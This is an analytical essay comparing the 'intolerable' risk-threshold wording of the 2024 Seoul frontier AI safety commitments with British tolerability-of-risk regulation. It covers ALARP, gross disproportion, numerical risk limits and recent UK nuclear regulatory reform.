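# British tolerability-of-risk doctrine and the "intolerable risk" wording in AI safety commitments

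## The Seoul commitments and the British regulator's vocabulary

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen technology companies made them on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight numbered commitments. Under the second, each company has to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

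British safety regulators have used the same family of words to sort industrial risks since 1988. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) shows these as a triangle, with risk rising towards the top. HSE would rule out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits, barring exceptional cases. The bottom region contains risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. The middle region contains risks that people will live with for some benefit, provided that whoever creates them keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE labels the top region "unacceptable" in the diagram but often calls it "intolerable" in the text.

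An AI company that sets a threshold for intolerable risk is using, knowingly or not, a word that has been part of British regulatory practice for decades. It is unclear whether the Seoul wording came from that practice.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of international AI summits, after one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and before one in Paris in February 2025. The opening-day press release, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China.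 The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of other Chinese developers conspicuous. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

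Each original signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company was to explain how it assesses severe risks, where it sets its thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The promises cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

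The commitments do not legally bind the companies. The text sets no penalties and gives no inspector the right to check compliance. For that reason, several people who welcomed the commitments in the UK government release treated them as a first step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

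Compliance has been patchy even with the simplest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, counted twelve published policies among the twenty signatories in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six companies with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, has since made part of the promise compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe their thresholds for "catastrophic risk".

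Governments issued a separate statement on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union also addressed thresholds, planning to identify the points at which risks from frontier models "would be severe" without safeguards. The statement does not use the word "intolerable".

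### The two British regulators

HSE enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act puts the legal responsibility for controlling a risk on the person or organisation that creates it, whom HSE calls the duty-holder. HSE's scheme of three regions began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear stations. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. In the revised edition, HSE remarked that the use of the word "tolerable" in this setting had been new. HSE distinguished tolerating a risk, which means keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, from accepting it, which means taking it "pretty well as it is".

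The 2001 document extended the scheme from nuclear stations to all risks under the 1974 Act. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate body since April 2014, now regulates nuclear sites. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) keeps the three regions at the centre of ONR's method. HSE is moving its own account of the scheme onto web pages, and stated in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

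### Hazard, risk and threshold

British regulators distinguish between a hazard and a risk, which are much the same thing in everyday English. For HSE, a hazard is a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, so a tank of flammable liquid is a hazard even if nobody ever brings a flame near it. The risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in some specified way.

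In the 1992 text HSE defined risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together" and gave the example of a steeplechaser approaching a high fence. Onlookers call the jump risky because a fall would be nasty, even if it is unlikely. An estimate therefore has to specify an event, its probability over some period and the severity of its consequences. Two risks with similar numerical values can still differ a good deal in character. ONR contrasts frequent small accidents, for which there are usually good records, with rare and very large ones, for which there is little past experience and far more uncertainty.

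Regulators also need to know whose risk they are measuring. *Individual risk* is the yearly chance that a particular kind of person dies, such as a worker at a plant or someone who lives next to it. HSE observed that the average Briton's chance of dying in a hang-glider might be one in twenty million, but the figure that matters is the one for people who go hang-gliding. To work out the risk to a plant's neighbour, analysts estimate how often each important failure would occur and how much dangerous material it would release. They then take account of the weather to calculate what dose would reach a hypothetical person at a given spot, and estimate the harm it would do. They add up the results for all the important failures to get the individual risk.

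*Societal risk* concerns accidents that kill many people at once. It needs its own measure because an individual's chance of death does not show how many people a single accident could kill. Suppose that a million people live around each of two plants. Accidents at the first kill one resident every year. The second has on average one accident in a thousand years, but it kills a thousand residents. Each resident's yearly chance of death is one in a million at both plants (for the second, 1/1,000 × 1,000/1,000,000), but few people would call them equally safe. HSE pointed out, with Chernobyl in mind, that a large accident also brings disruption, fear and questions about who was accountable.

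Most of the dangers that AI companies write about are of this large-scale kind. According to METR, the threats that appear most often in their frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on targets such as critical infrastructure, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. None of these is confined to a site, and there is no obvious nearby resident whose individual risk could be calculated.

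HSE and the Seoul commitments both use the term *residual risk* for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. HSE expects duty-holders to keep residual risks in the middle region as low as reasonably practicable, and the Seoul signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

A *risk threshold* is a limit on likelihood and severity together. For example, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in five thousand per year. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes includes one for the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical,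 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

That sentence gives no probability and no number of deaths. It comes closer to describing a hazard than to measuring a risk. To turn it into a risk, someone would have to estimate how many people would try, how often the safeguards would fail and how many would die as a result. The Seoul text permits both kinds of threshold, and others based on safeguards or on the setting in which a model is used, as long as people can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Officials did not always distinguish between the two. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the release that closed the summit, "shared risk thresholds" include agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

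### Three meanings of "derives from"

The claim that the Seoul wording derives from the British doctrine could mean that the drafters borrowed it deliberately, that it reached them indirectly through other people and documents, or merely that they happened to use the same English word, which is hardly derivation at all. Which of these is true affects how one should read the differences between the two systems. If the drafters had HSE's scheme in front of them, any omissions were probably deliberate. If the word reached them indirectly, parts of the doctrine may simply have been lost along the way. If they never encountered the doctrine, they omitted nothing, and the British system is useful as a comparison but doesn't explain the text.

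Deliberate borrowing would be the easiest to prove, given a drafter's own account, a marked-up draft that refers to HSE, or the minutes of a meeting with HSE or ONR staff. Without those, the wording alone might be enough if it reproduced something peculiar to the British scheme, such as the phrase "reasonably practicable" or the middle region with its conditions. HSE did write in 2001, in a passage on chemicals in the workplace, that exposure above a certain kind of legal limit "is deemed intolerable", but a match of two common words is much weaker evidence. "Deem" is stock official English, and a drafter copying from HSE's triangle would have found the label "unacceptable" at the top of it.

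The Seoul drafters could have inherited HSE's vocabulary indirectly, without ever having heard of HSE. An engineer might have moved from the nuclear industry to AI policy and kept the old terms, or a research paper might have explained AI thresholds using HSE's regions and been read by someone in government. Showing this would require evidence of each step, all of it from before May 2024. A 2025 paper comparing AI thresholds with the British regions cannot show where a sentence written in 2024 came from. HSE intended its ideas to spread. It reported in 1992 that the approach had "attracted world-wide attention", and in 2001 it named informing other regulators as one of its aims. This makes indirect inheritance plausible but is not evidence for any particular step. Similarity would not be enough either, since HSE and the Seoul drafters could both have drawn on more general risk-management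 language.

The view that the drafters of the companies' text chose "intolerable" independently of the British doctrine gains support when people treat the word as one of several strong adjectives. In the UK government release, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, described the same thresholds as "red lines" beyond which AI development would become "unacceptably dangerous to public safety", and the ministers used "severe". These examples are weak evidence because they don't show what the drafters had in mind. Better evidence would be successive drafts in which the adjective changed without comment, or earlier AI documents that used "intolerable" and had no British connection. Even then, independence would be hard to establish outright, because a gap in the records is weak evidence that no contact took place. Both explanations could also be partly true. One drafter may have chosen the word because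 it sounded right, and a colleague who knew the HSE documents may have been glad to keep it.

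## The duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when risks are already below HSE's upper limit. This duty is law, and a court can punish an employer for breaching it, whereas HSE's three regions of risk are regulatory policy. By contrast, an AI company that keeps its models below its own threshold has done what it promised at Seoul about that threshold.

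*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) last reissued in October 2025, distinguishes the level of a risk from whether the duty-holder has met the legal duty to reduce it. A risk may be small enough that ONR pays it little attention, even though the duty-holder has not yet done everything the law requires. A risk may also remain unacceptably high after the duty-holder has done everything reasonably practicable.

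### Edwards and the 1974 Act

The phrase got its accepted meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide what the mine's owner must show to prove that preventing the collapse was not reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff new to the regulator, quotes the ruling. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

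The test therefore favours safety. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will adopt a measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, HSE says that spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not be.

Parliament built the 1974 Act around the same phrase. Section 2 sets out an employer's duty to its employees, and section 3 its duty to anyone else the work might endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Breach of either duty is a criminal offence. Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof, so the accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Nobody needs to have been hurt; according to ONR, a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is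 enough.

The Act requires risk to be reduced "so far as is reasonably practicable", while engineers and risk specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE regards these as one test and tells its staff to treat the terms as interchangeable, except when drafting formal legal documents. As a result, a phrase from a mining case now applies to the middle region of HSE's triangle.

The European Commission challenged the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the British duty to employees, arguing that they weakened a 1989 European directive requiring employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work. The Commission read the directive as making employers liable for any harm that work did to their employees' health, with narrow exceptions for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Court of Justice dismissed the action in 2007 (Case C-127/05),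 holding that the directive did not require liability without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The United Kingdom kept the phrase, but the court did not rule on how disproportionate the burden of a precaution must be to the risk before an employer may omit it.

### From good practice to "why have I not done it?"

Few employers ever weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. They begin with good practice, which is HSE's term for standards of risk control that it recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court, with approved codes of practice first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and, last, the unwritten habits of an industry. ONR tells its inspectors not to ask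 for the very highest standard of control. An employer may also use a different method if it can show that it protects people at least as well.

Good practice may not be enough where the hazard is large or the technology is new. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of major chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, reduced the rest of the procedure to two questions for the operator. The operator first asks "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and lists possible measures. HSE expected that in most cases the list would include at least one measure short of shutting the plant. The operator then asks of each measure, "Why have I not done it?" The operator has to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds, unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

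ONR asks the same two questions and expects designers to begin with the safest option. It prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. Where several measures pass the test, the operator has to adopt all of them. A second circular, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for its hazardous installations inspectors, ruled out choosing a significantly cheaper option that protects people less.

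Under the rules, the cost of a measure includes buying and installing it, training people to use it and any profit lost, but only for the extra days of plant shutdown it causes. Any savings to the operator, such as cheaper plant replacement, come off the cost. The benefit includes avoided deaths and injuries and, where an accident would spread beyond the site, avoided clean-up costs. If a measure shifts danger onto someone else, the operator has to subtract that danger from the benefit. HSE's example was a plant that stores a chemical in drums instead of a bulk tank, which may protect the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. ONR disregards whether the duty-holder can afford the measure.

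The weighing is harder when the risk is poorly understood. HSE told its inspectors to lean towards precaution if there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur, however remote the chance, and if the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. A plausible causal hypothesis could count as good reason, even without direct evidence.

### Putting a number on "gross"

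No statute or judgment fixes how far a measure's cost must exceed its safety benefit to be grossly disproportionate. Most decisions rest on argument and professional judgement, but for high hazards the operator may express both cost and benefit in money. In such cases, HSE's inspectors calculated a *proportion factor*. They divided the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divided the result by the value of preventing a fatality, the sum British officials use for one statistical death avoided. A factor of 1 means that the measure's cost equals the value of its safety benefit.

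The factor at which an operator may refuse a measure rises with the risk people already face. For risks close to broadly acceptable, the circular for hazardous installations put the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, since the estimates are too rough to tell the two apart. At the boundary with unacceptable risk it was at least 10, and inspectors used their judgement to set it for risks in between. The COMAH circular described 10 as a suggested upper value and said it was still unclear how the factor should rise to it. The two documents therefore differ on whether 10 is the minimum or the maximum at the boundary. Beyond the boundary, the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and HSE did not consider cost-benefit analysis applicable.

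HSE has withdrawn both circulars, so the range of 1 to 10 is evidence of how inspectors have reasoned, not a current HSE rule. Similar figures remain in ONR's guide and come from John Locke, a former director general of HSE. At the Sizewell B inquiry, Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher risks to the public.

The value of preventing a fatality has also changed. The two circulars used about £1m and, in 2008 money, about £1.65m. A comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the Prime Minister on speeding up British nuclear projects without compromising safety, implies a more recent figure of roughly £2m. Fingleton complained that the HS2 railway spent £100m on a tunnel to shield about 300 bats. That is about £330,000 per bat, which he reckoned was one-sixth of the Treasury's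 value for a human life. The £2m is the value placed on small reductions in risk, spread over many people, that add up to one fewer death on average, rather than the value of any particular person's life.

Suppose that an accident at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, and that analysts put its frequency at 4 in 10,000 per year. A new shut-off system would cut this to 1 in 10,000 for the 25 years the plant has left. The number of deaths it prevents, on average, is

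3/10,000 × 20 × 25 = 0.15.

At £2m each, that is worth £0.3m, leaving aside injuries, damage and any discounting of future years.

If the system costs £1.5m, the ratio of cost to benefit is 5, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. The operator has to install it if the factor is 10, but could refuse if the factor is 2. A factor of 10 is more likely here because the accident is close to the intolerable limit. The COMAH circular extended HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people to accidents of other sizes, permitting a higher frequency for those with fewer deaths. For 20 deaths, the limit is about 5 in 10,000 per year.

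Suppose the only available system costs £9m. The ratio of cost to benefit is then 30, so the operator may decline it even if the disproportion factor is 10, though ONR would still expect the operator to look for partial or cheaper versions.

These answers depend on estimates of how often an accident will happen, which HSE warned may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If both frequencies in the example were ten times higher, the £9m system would have a ratio of 3 and the operator would have to buy it. If they were ten times lower, the £1.5m system would have a ratio of 50. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis as part of an argument but not as the whole of it, and does not let operators use it to justify intolerable risks or poor engineering.

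### Does the test breed excess caution?

One objection to a factor of 10 is that the same money might save more lives in a hospital or on the roads. The factor can oblige an operator to spend up to £20m for each statistical death it prevents, ten times what officials would count as the benefit.

Fingleton's objection is more about how people behave. Operators expect arguing with a regulator to take more effort than adding another safeguard, so they add the safeguard. During the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some ONR inspectors also questioned the position of the reactor's spent fuel pool, and one alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The original design was eventually accepted, after a good deal of time and money had been spent.

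The UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles that officials drew up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, acknowledges that people find it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough". Cautious assumptions can accumulate through an assessment until the result no longer reflects the actual chance of harm. The extra precaution sometimes increases a different risk.

HSE replies that excess caution comes from misunderstanding the duty, and its guide for new staff lists several such fallacies. The duty does not oblige employers to raise standards continually or to adopt every control anyone can think of. A precaution does not become compulsory because a few unusually careful firms have taken it. Compliance also does not rule out accidents, since a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable will still sometimes lead to harm.

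Fingleton's own cases fit this reply rather well, because they are better evidence of timid operators and unhelpful inspectors than of a bad test. The Review calls the alternatives to the fuel pool "grossly disproportionate". If they were, the existing test, properly applied, would have ruled them out. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94m and nine months on one programme under the existing law by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection.

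Even if every inspector understands the law perfectly, operators still have a reason to overspend. An operator that does too little risks prosecution, with the burden of proof against it, while one that does too much only loses money. When nobody can say where "gross" disproportion begins, overspending is safer. More use of cost-benefit analysis might help. Fingleton found that most operators make little use of it and defend their decisions with qualitative arguments, which makes it hard for them to argue to a regulator that a measure isn't worth the cost.

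### The attempt to replace "gross"

There is also some doubt about whether the test requires gross disproportion. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011) was a textile worker's claim for hearing damage from factory noise, brought under the Factories Act 1961, which also used the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", because the statute requires an employer only to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable.

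Fingleton reports disagreement over whether this remark is binding. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), by a lawyer at Burges Salmon, attributes it to the court as a whole, although the passage Nail quotes includes the words "in my view". ONR's 2025 guide still takes the test from Edwards and later rulings.

Recommendation 8 of the Review would drop the gross disproportion test. Ministers would make regulations under which a measure is necessary if it is proportionate to the risk. Anyone applying the test would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the degree of harm, the number of people affected, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. They would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton argues that Britain is an outlier because other countries do not use gross disproportion and the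 International Commission on Radiological Protection refers only to proportionate decisions.

Nail welcomed the recommendation and expected it to matter well beyond the nuclear industry, because the 1974 Act covers nearly all work. Burges Salmon has an interest in the recommendation, since the firm had proposed a test to Fingleton's taskforce that Nail describes as the same in substance.

Most of the items on Fingleton's list are already part of the Edwards weighing. The changes are that the weighing would no longer favour safety from the start, and that the value of the activity would count. In the worked example, the operator could plausibly refuse the £1.5m system, especially if installing it would delay something the government wanted. It is less clear that the new test would be easier to predict, since the list doesn't specify how much weight each item should carry.

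The UK Government's formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the term rather than abolish it. An annex refers instead to clarifying the legal definition of proportionality, "having regard to" Fingleton's suggestions, which leaves open whether the term will be defined or abolished. Fingleton had proposed using section 50 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, but that section deals with procedure, including when a minister has to consult HSE and ONR. The government plans instead to use section 15, which contains the power to make health and safety regulations.

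Ministers limited the promise in two ways that matter more than the drafting. In a statement to the UK Parliament, they said they would clarify proportionality "in nuclear", so the change may not reach the chemical plants and building sites that the Act also covers. They also said protection for workers and the public would not fall. If they mean this strictly, an operator that has to install the £1.5m system today should still have to install it afterwards, and the new definition could save only the effort of arguing over whether to install it.

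The government planned to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026 and to finish by the end of the year. Progress on the wider programme has been slow. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), published in September, gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for the reforms as a whole. As the article describes it, ONR's letter to the new Chancellor, John Healey, covers revised safety case guidance and better coordination between regulators but does not mention a new legal test. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations, and that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

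ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It consulted from July to September on new Safety Assessment Principles, the standards its inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases, and planned to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to speeding up the reforms. In an October briefing that appears in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government is relying on assumption instead of evidence and playing down the safety risks. They suspect that part of the pressure for faster reform comes from the cost of maintaining Britain's capacity to build nuclear submarines.

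## The three regions of risk and their numerical limits

Two numerical limits separate HSE's three regions of risk. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and the lower one is 1 in 1,000,000. HSE based these figures largely on risks that people already ran.

### From Sizewell to every workplace

Sir Frank Layfield found at the Sizewell B inquiry that the nuclear inspectors and the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the reactor, were using different safety criteria. According to HSE's Safety Assessment Principles of 1992, he wanted them to "eliminate avoidable inconsistencies". He also thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. He wanted HSE to produce a document that the public, experts and Parliament could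 respond to.

HSE recalled in 1992 that many experts had thought risk figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. Others had said openly that a public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

HSE published the document in February 1988. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a later account, describes it as a response to the need to stop treating things as either safe or not safe. Twenty-four organisations and individuals had commented by July, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The Health and Safety Commission, then HSE's parent body, agreed with its nuclear advisers that the proposed risk levels for new stations should be tolerable, as long as strict regulation continued.

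Michael Barnes QC then examined the document at a public inquiry into another proposed reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. He broadly accepted HSE's account of the risks but proposed stricter figures, and HSE took up some of his findings in the 1992 edition.

In May 1999 HSE circulated a draft that extended the approach to all risks under the 1974 Act. Public anxiety about mad cow disease, food and railway safety had increased the demand for regulators to explain their decisions. HSE received more than 150 responses, and reported in the final 2001 version that none had identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

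### Unacceptable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

In 1992 HSE thought the tests that separate the three regions were very similar to those people use in daily life. It called risks above the upper limit "intolerable" and said nobody could justify them "in any ordinary circumstances". In 2001 HSE still used the heading "Intolerable risks" for its examples of legally banned activities, such as the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain. ONR now uses "unacceptable". There is no sign that the regulators mean different things by the two words.

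The exceptions to the ban on unacceptable risks are narrow. HSE mentions emergency crews, who may briefly have to accept risks in the top region to save lives. ONR deals with a harder case, old storage plants that contain a large hazard and cannot simply be switched off. It lets an operator continue above one of its non-statutory upper limits only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

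In addition to the ALARP duty, a tolerable risk must be properly assessed using the best available scientific evidence or advice, and reviewed periodically in case new knowledge or techniques make further reduction practicable. In return for such risks, people get jobs, cheaper goods, convenience, or a supply of electricity and water. Most activities in the nuclear industry are in this region, according to ONR.

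A tolerable risk may still be unacceptable to the people who bear it. A dam, for example, endangers those who live near it, while many of those who benefit live further away. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it means that society as a whole is willing to live with it, even though some individuals might not agree to have it imposed on them. An operator who took "tolerable" to mean "acceptable" could reduce a risk to just below the upper limit and leave it there, but HSE insisted in 1992 that employers had a legal duty to do better than the level "regarded as just tolerable".

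Risks in the broadly acceptable region typically come from activities that are not very hazardous in themselves, or from hazardous ones that operators can readily control.

HSE said the scheme combined three principles that regulators elsewhere had used separately. The upper limit reflects equity, the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum level of protection. Below it, regulators mostly weigh costs against benefits. In all three regions they also expect good technical practice. HSE thought each principle inadequate by itself. A regulator concerned only with equity tends to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, while one who only weighs costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A regulator who required the best technology everywhere would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

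### How HSE chose the individual limits

The upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. HSE took this to be about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers faced a risk close to this limit. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher one.

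HSE thought the maximum for the public should be at least ten times lower than for workers, and settled on 1 in 10,000 from any one large industrial plant, which happened to match the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. The lower limit, 1 in 1,000,000, was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small does not worry people or change how they behave, provided they gain something from it and someone takes proper precautions.

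Barnes had wanted 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, since they could broadly achieve it. He had also suggested an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE thought this useful only as a check for managers, because the average depends on how many temporary staff and non-radiation workers it includes.

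All three limits reappear in the 2001 text, which applies the lower one to both workers and the public. HSE was less confident about the upper limits and admitted that they "rarely bite". It had derived them for the activities hardest to control, and most British industries did much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. These industry averages conceal riskier jobs, but they suggest that an employer who merely kept below 1 in 1,000 would be doing badly.

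The figures have no legal force, and HSE called them "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", which regulators might have to adapt to public concerns. ONR takes the same view of its own targets, apart from upper limits that come directly from the radiation regulations. Exceeding any other target is not an offence in itself, but ONR treats it as a strong sign that the operator could reasonably do more.

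HSE also used different figures for different decisions. It would advise against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million. This limit was ten times stricter than the general one for the public, because refusing permission for houses that have not been built costs relatively little.

For many hazards, HSE set no limit on the probability of death. When it wrote the 2001 document, the law set maximum exposure limits for substances, such as carcinogens, that had no identifiable safe level. HSE placed these limits at the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, although the chance of illness at those exposures was usually unknown. It set each limit at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control.

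### The limit for accidents that kill fifty people

HSE's criterion for large accidents (50 or more deaths at a frequency above 1 in 5,000 per year) came from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. The study led to safety improvements, Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE treated this as evidence of what society would put up with, but warned that the criterion might not suit very different accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

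The number of deaths is harder to trace. An appendix to HSE's 1992 document describes how an advisory committee on dangerous substances used Canvey to set an upper limit of 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. The 2001 text cites both Canvey and the committee's endorsement, but gives a limit of 50 deaths at the same frequency. HSE's passage on the criterion does not explain the difference.

It is a large difference, as one can see by extending both limits to accidents of other sizes. Risk analysts do this with an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The committee and HSE's later circular for chemical sites both drew the limit as a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. This means that F × N stays constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. For the committee's limit, the constant is 500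 × 1/5,000 = 0.1. For the 2001 criterion it is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, which gives

F = 0.01/N.

The later limit is therefore ten times stricter for an accident of any size. For example, it allows accidents that kill 10 or more people at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, while the committee's limit would have allowed 1 in 100 per year.

HSE recognised that people take many deaths in one accident more seriously than the same number spread over separate accidents, but a slope of −1 makes no allowance for this. A steeper line would, but someone would have to decide how steep to make it.

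For nuclear accidents, HSE compared Canvey with the Thames Barrier, whose specification required a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 per year that a freak tide would overtop it. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 per year was perhaps the highest risk society would tolerate for a major disaster it had little choice about, and that society might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, where it had some choice. In 1988 HSE had also proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. It dropped this limit in 1992 because companies would propose stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

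### When public concern outweighs the numbers

HSE places a risk on its triangle according to the danger to individuals and what it calls *societal concerns*. These include the number of people an accident could kill, the political reaction to it, and the loss of trust in those who were supposed to prevent it. HSE found such concerns most common where a hazard is hard to judge intuitively, threatens children or other vulnerable people, or benefits one group or generation at the expense of another.

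Concern about a risk can lead HSE to act even when the risk is below the lower limit, as it did with deaths from gas in the late 1990s. The yearly risk, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was about 1 in 1,510,000. But some of the deaths occurred because unscrupulous landlords had avoided the cost of simple checks on gas heaters, and their tenants were often young. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks. The national average was a poor measure of the risk in a badly maintained flat, and it did not take into account who was at fault.

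In rare cases, concern can lead to an outright ban. Regulations in 1998 kept a ban on people under 18 doing certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture. The historical reasons for the ban were mainly ethical, and public consultation confirmed that people were still uneasy about young people doing this work.

Public concern is not always proportionate to danger. HSE described research on how news coverage and quarrels among experts can amplify a small risk until it provokes a massive reaction, while larger risks go unnoticed. A regulator that follows concern too closely could spend most of its effort on the risks most recently in the news. HSE offered no formula for avoiding this and called such decisions "intensely political". According to its circular for hazardous installations, however, operators generally have to consider only individual and societal risk when showing that they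 have done enough. HSE takes account of the wider concerns when it develops the regulations.

### Criticisms of the limits

Safety engineers complain that their colleagues often apply the limits to the wrong quantity. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they have met as consultants to hazardous industries. Many occur in layer of protection analysis, where engineers check, one accident scenario at a time, whether the plant has enough safeguards. The limit for an individual, however, applies to that person's combined risk from many scenarios. If engineers allow each of ten scenarios to expose a worker to a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the worker's total risk is about 1 in 100 per year.

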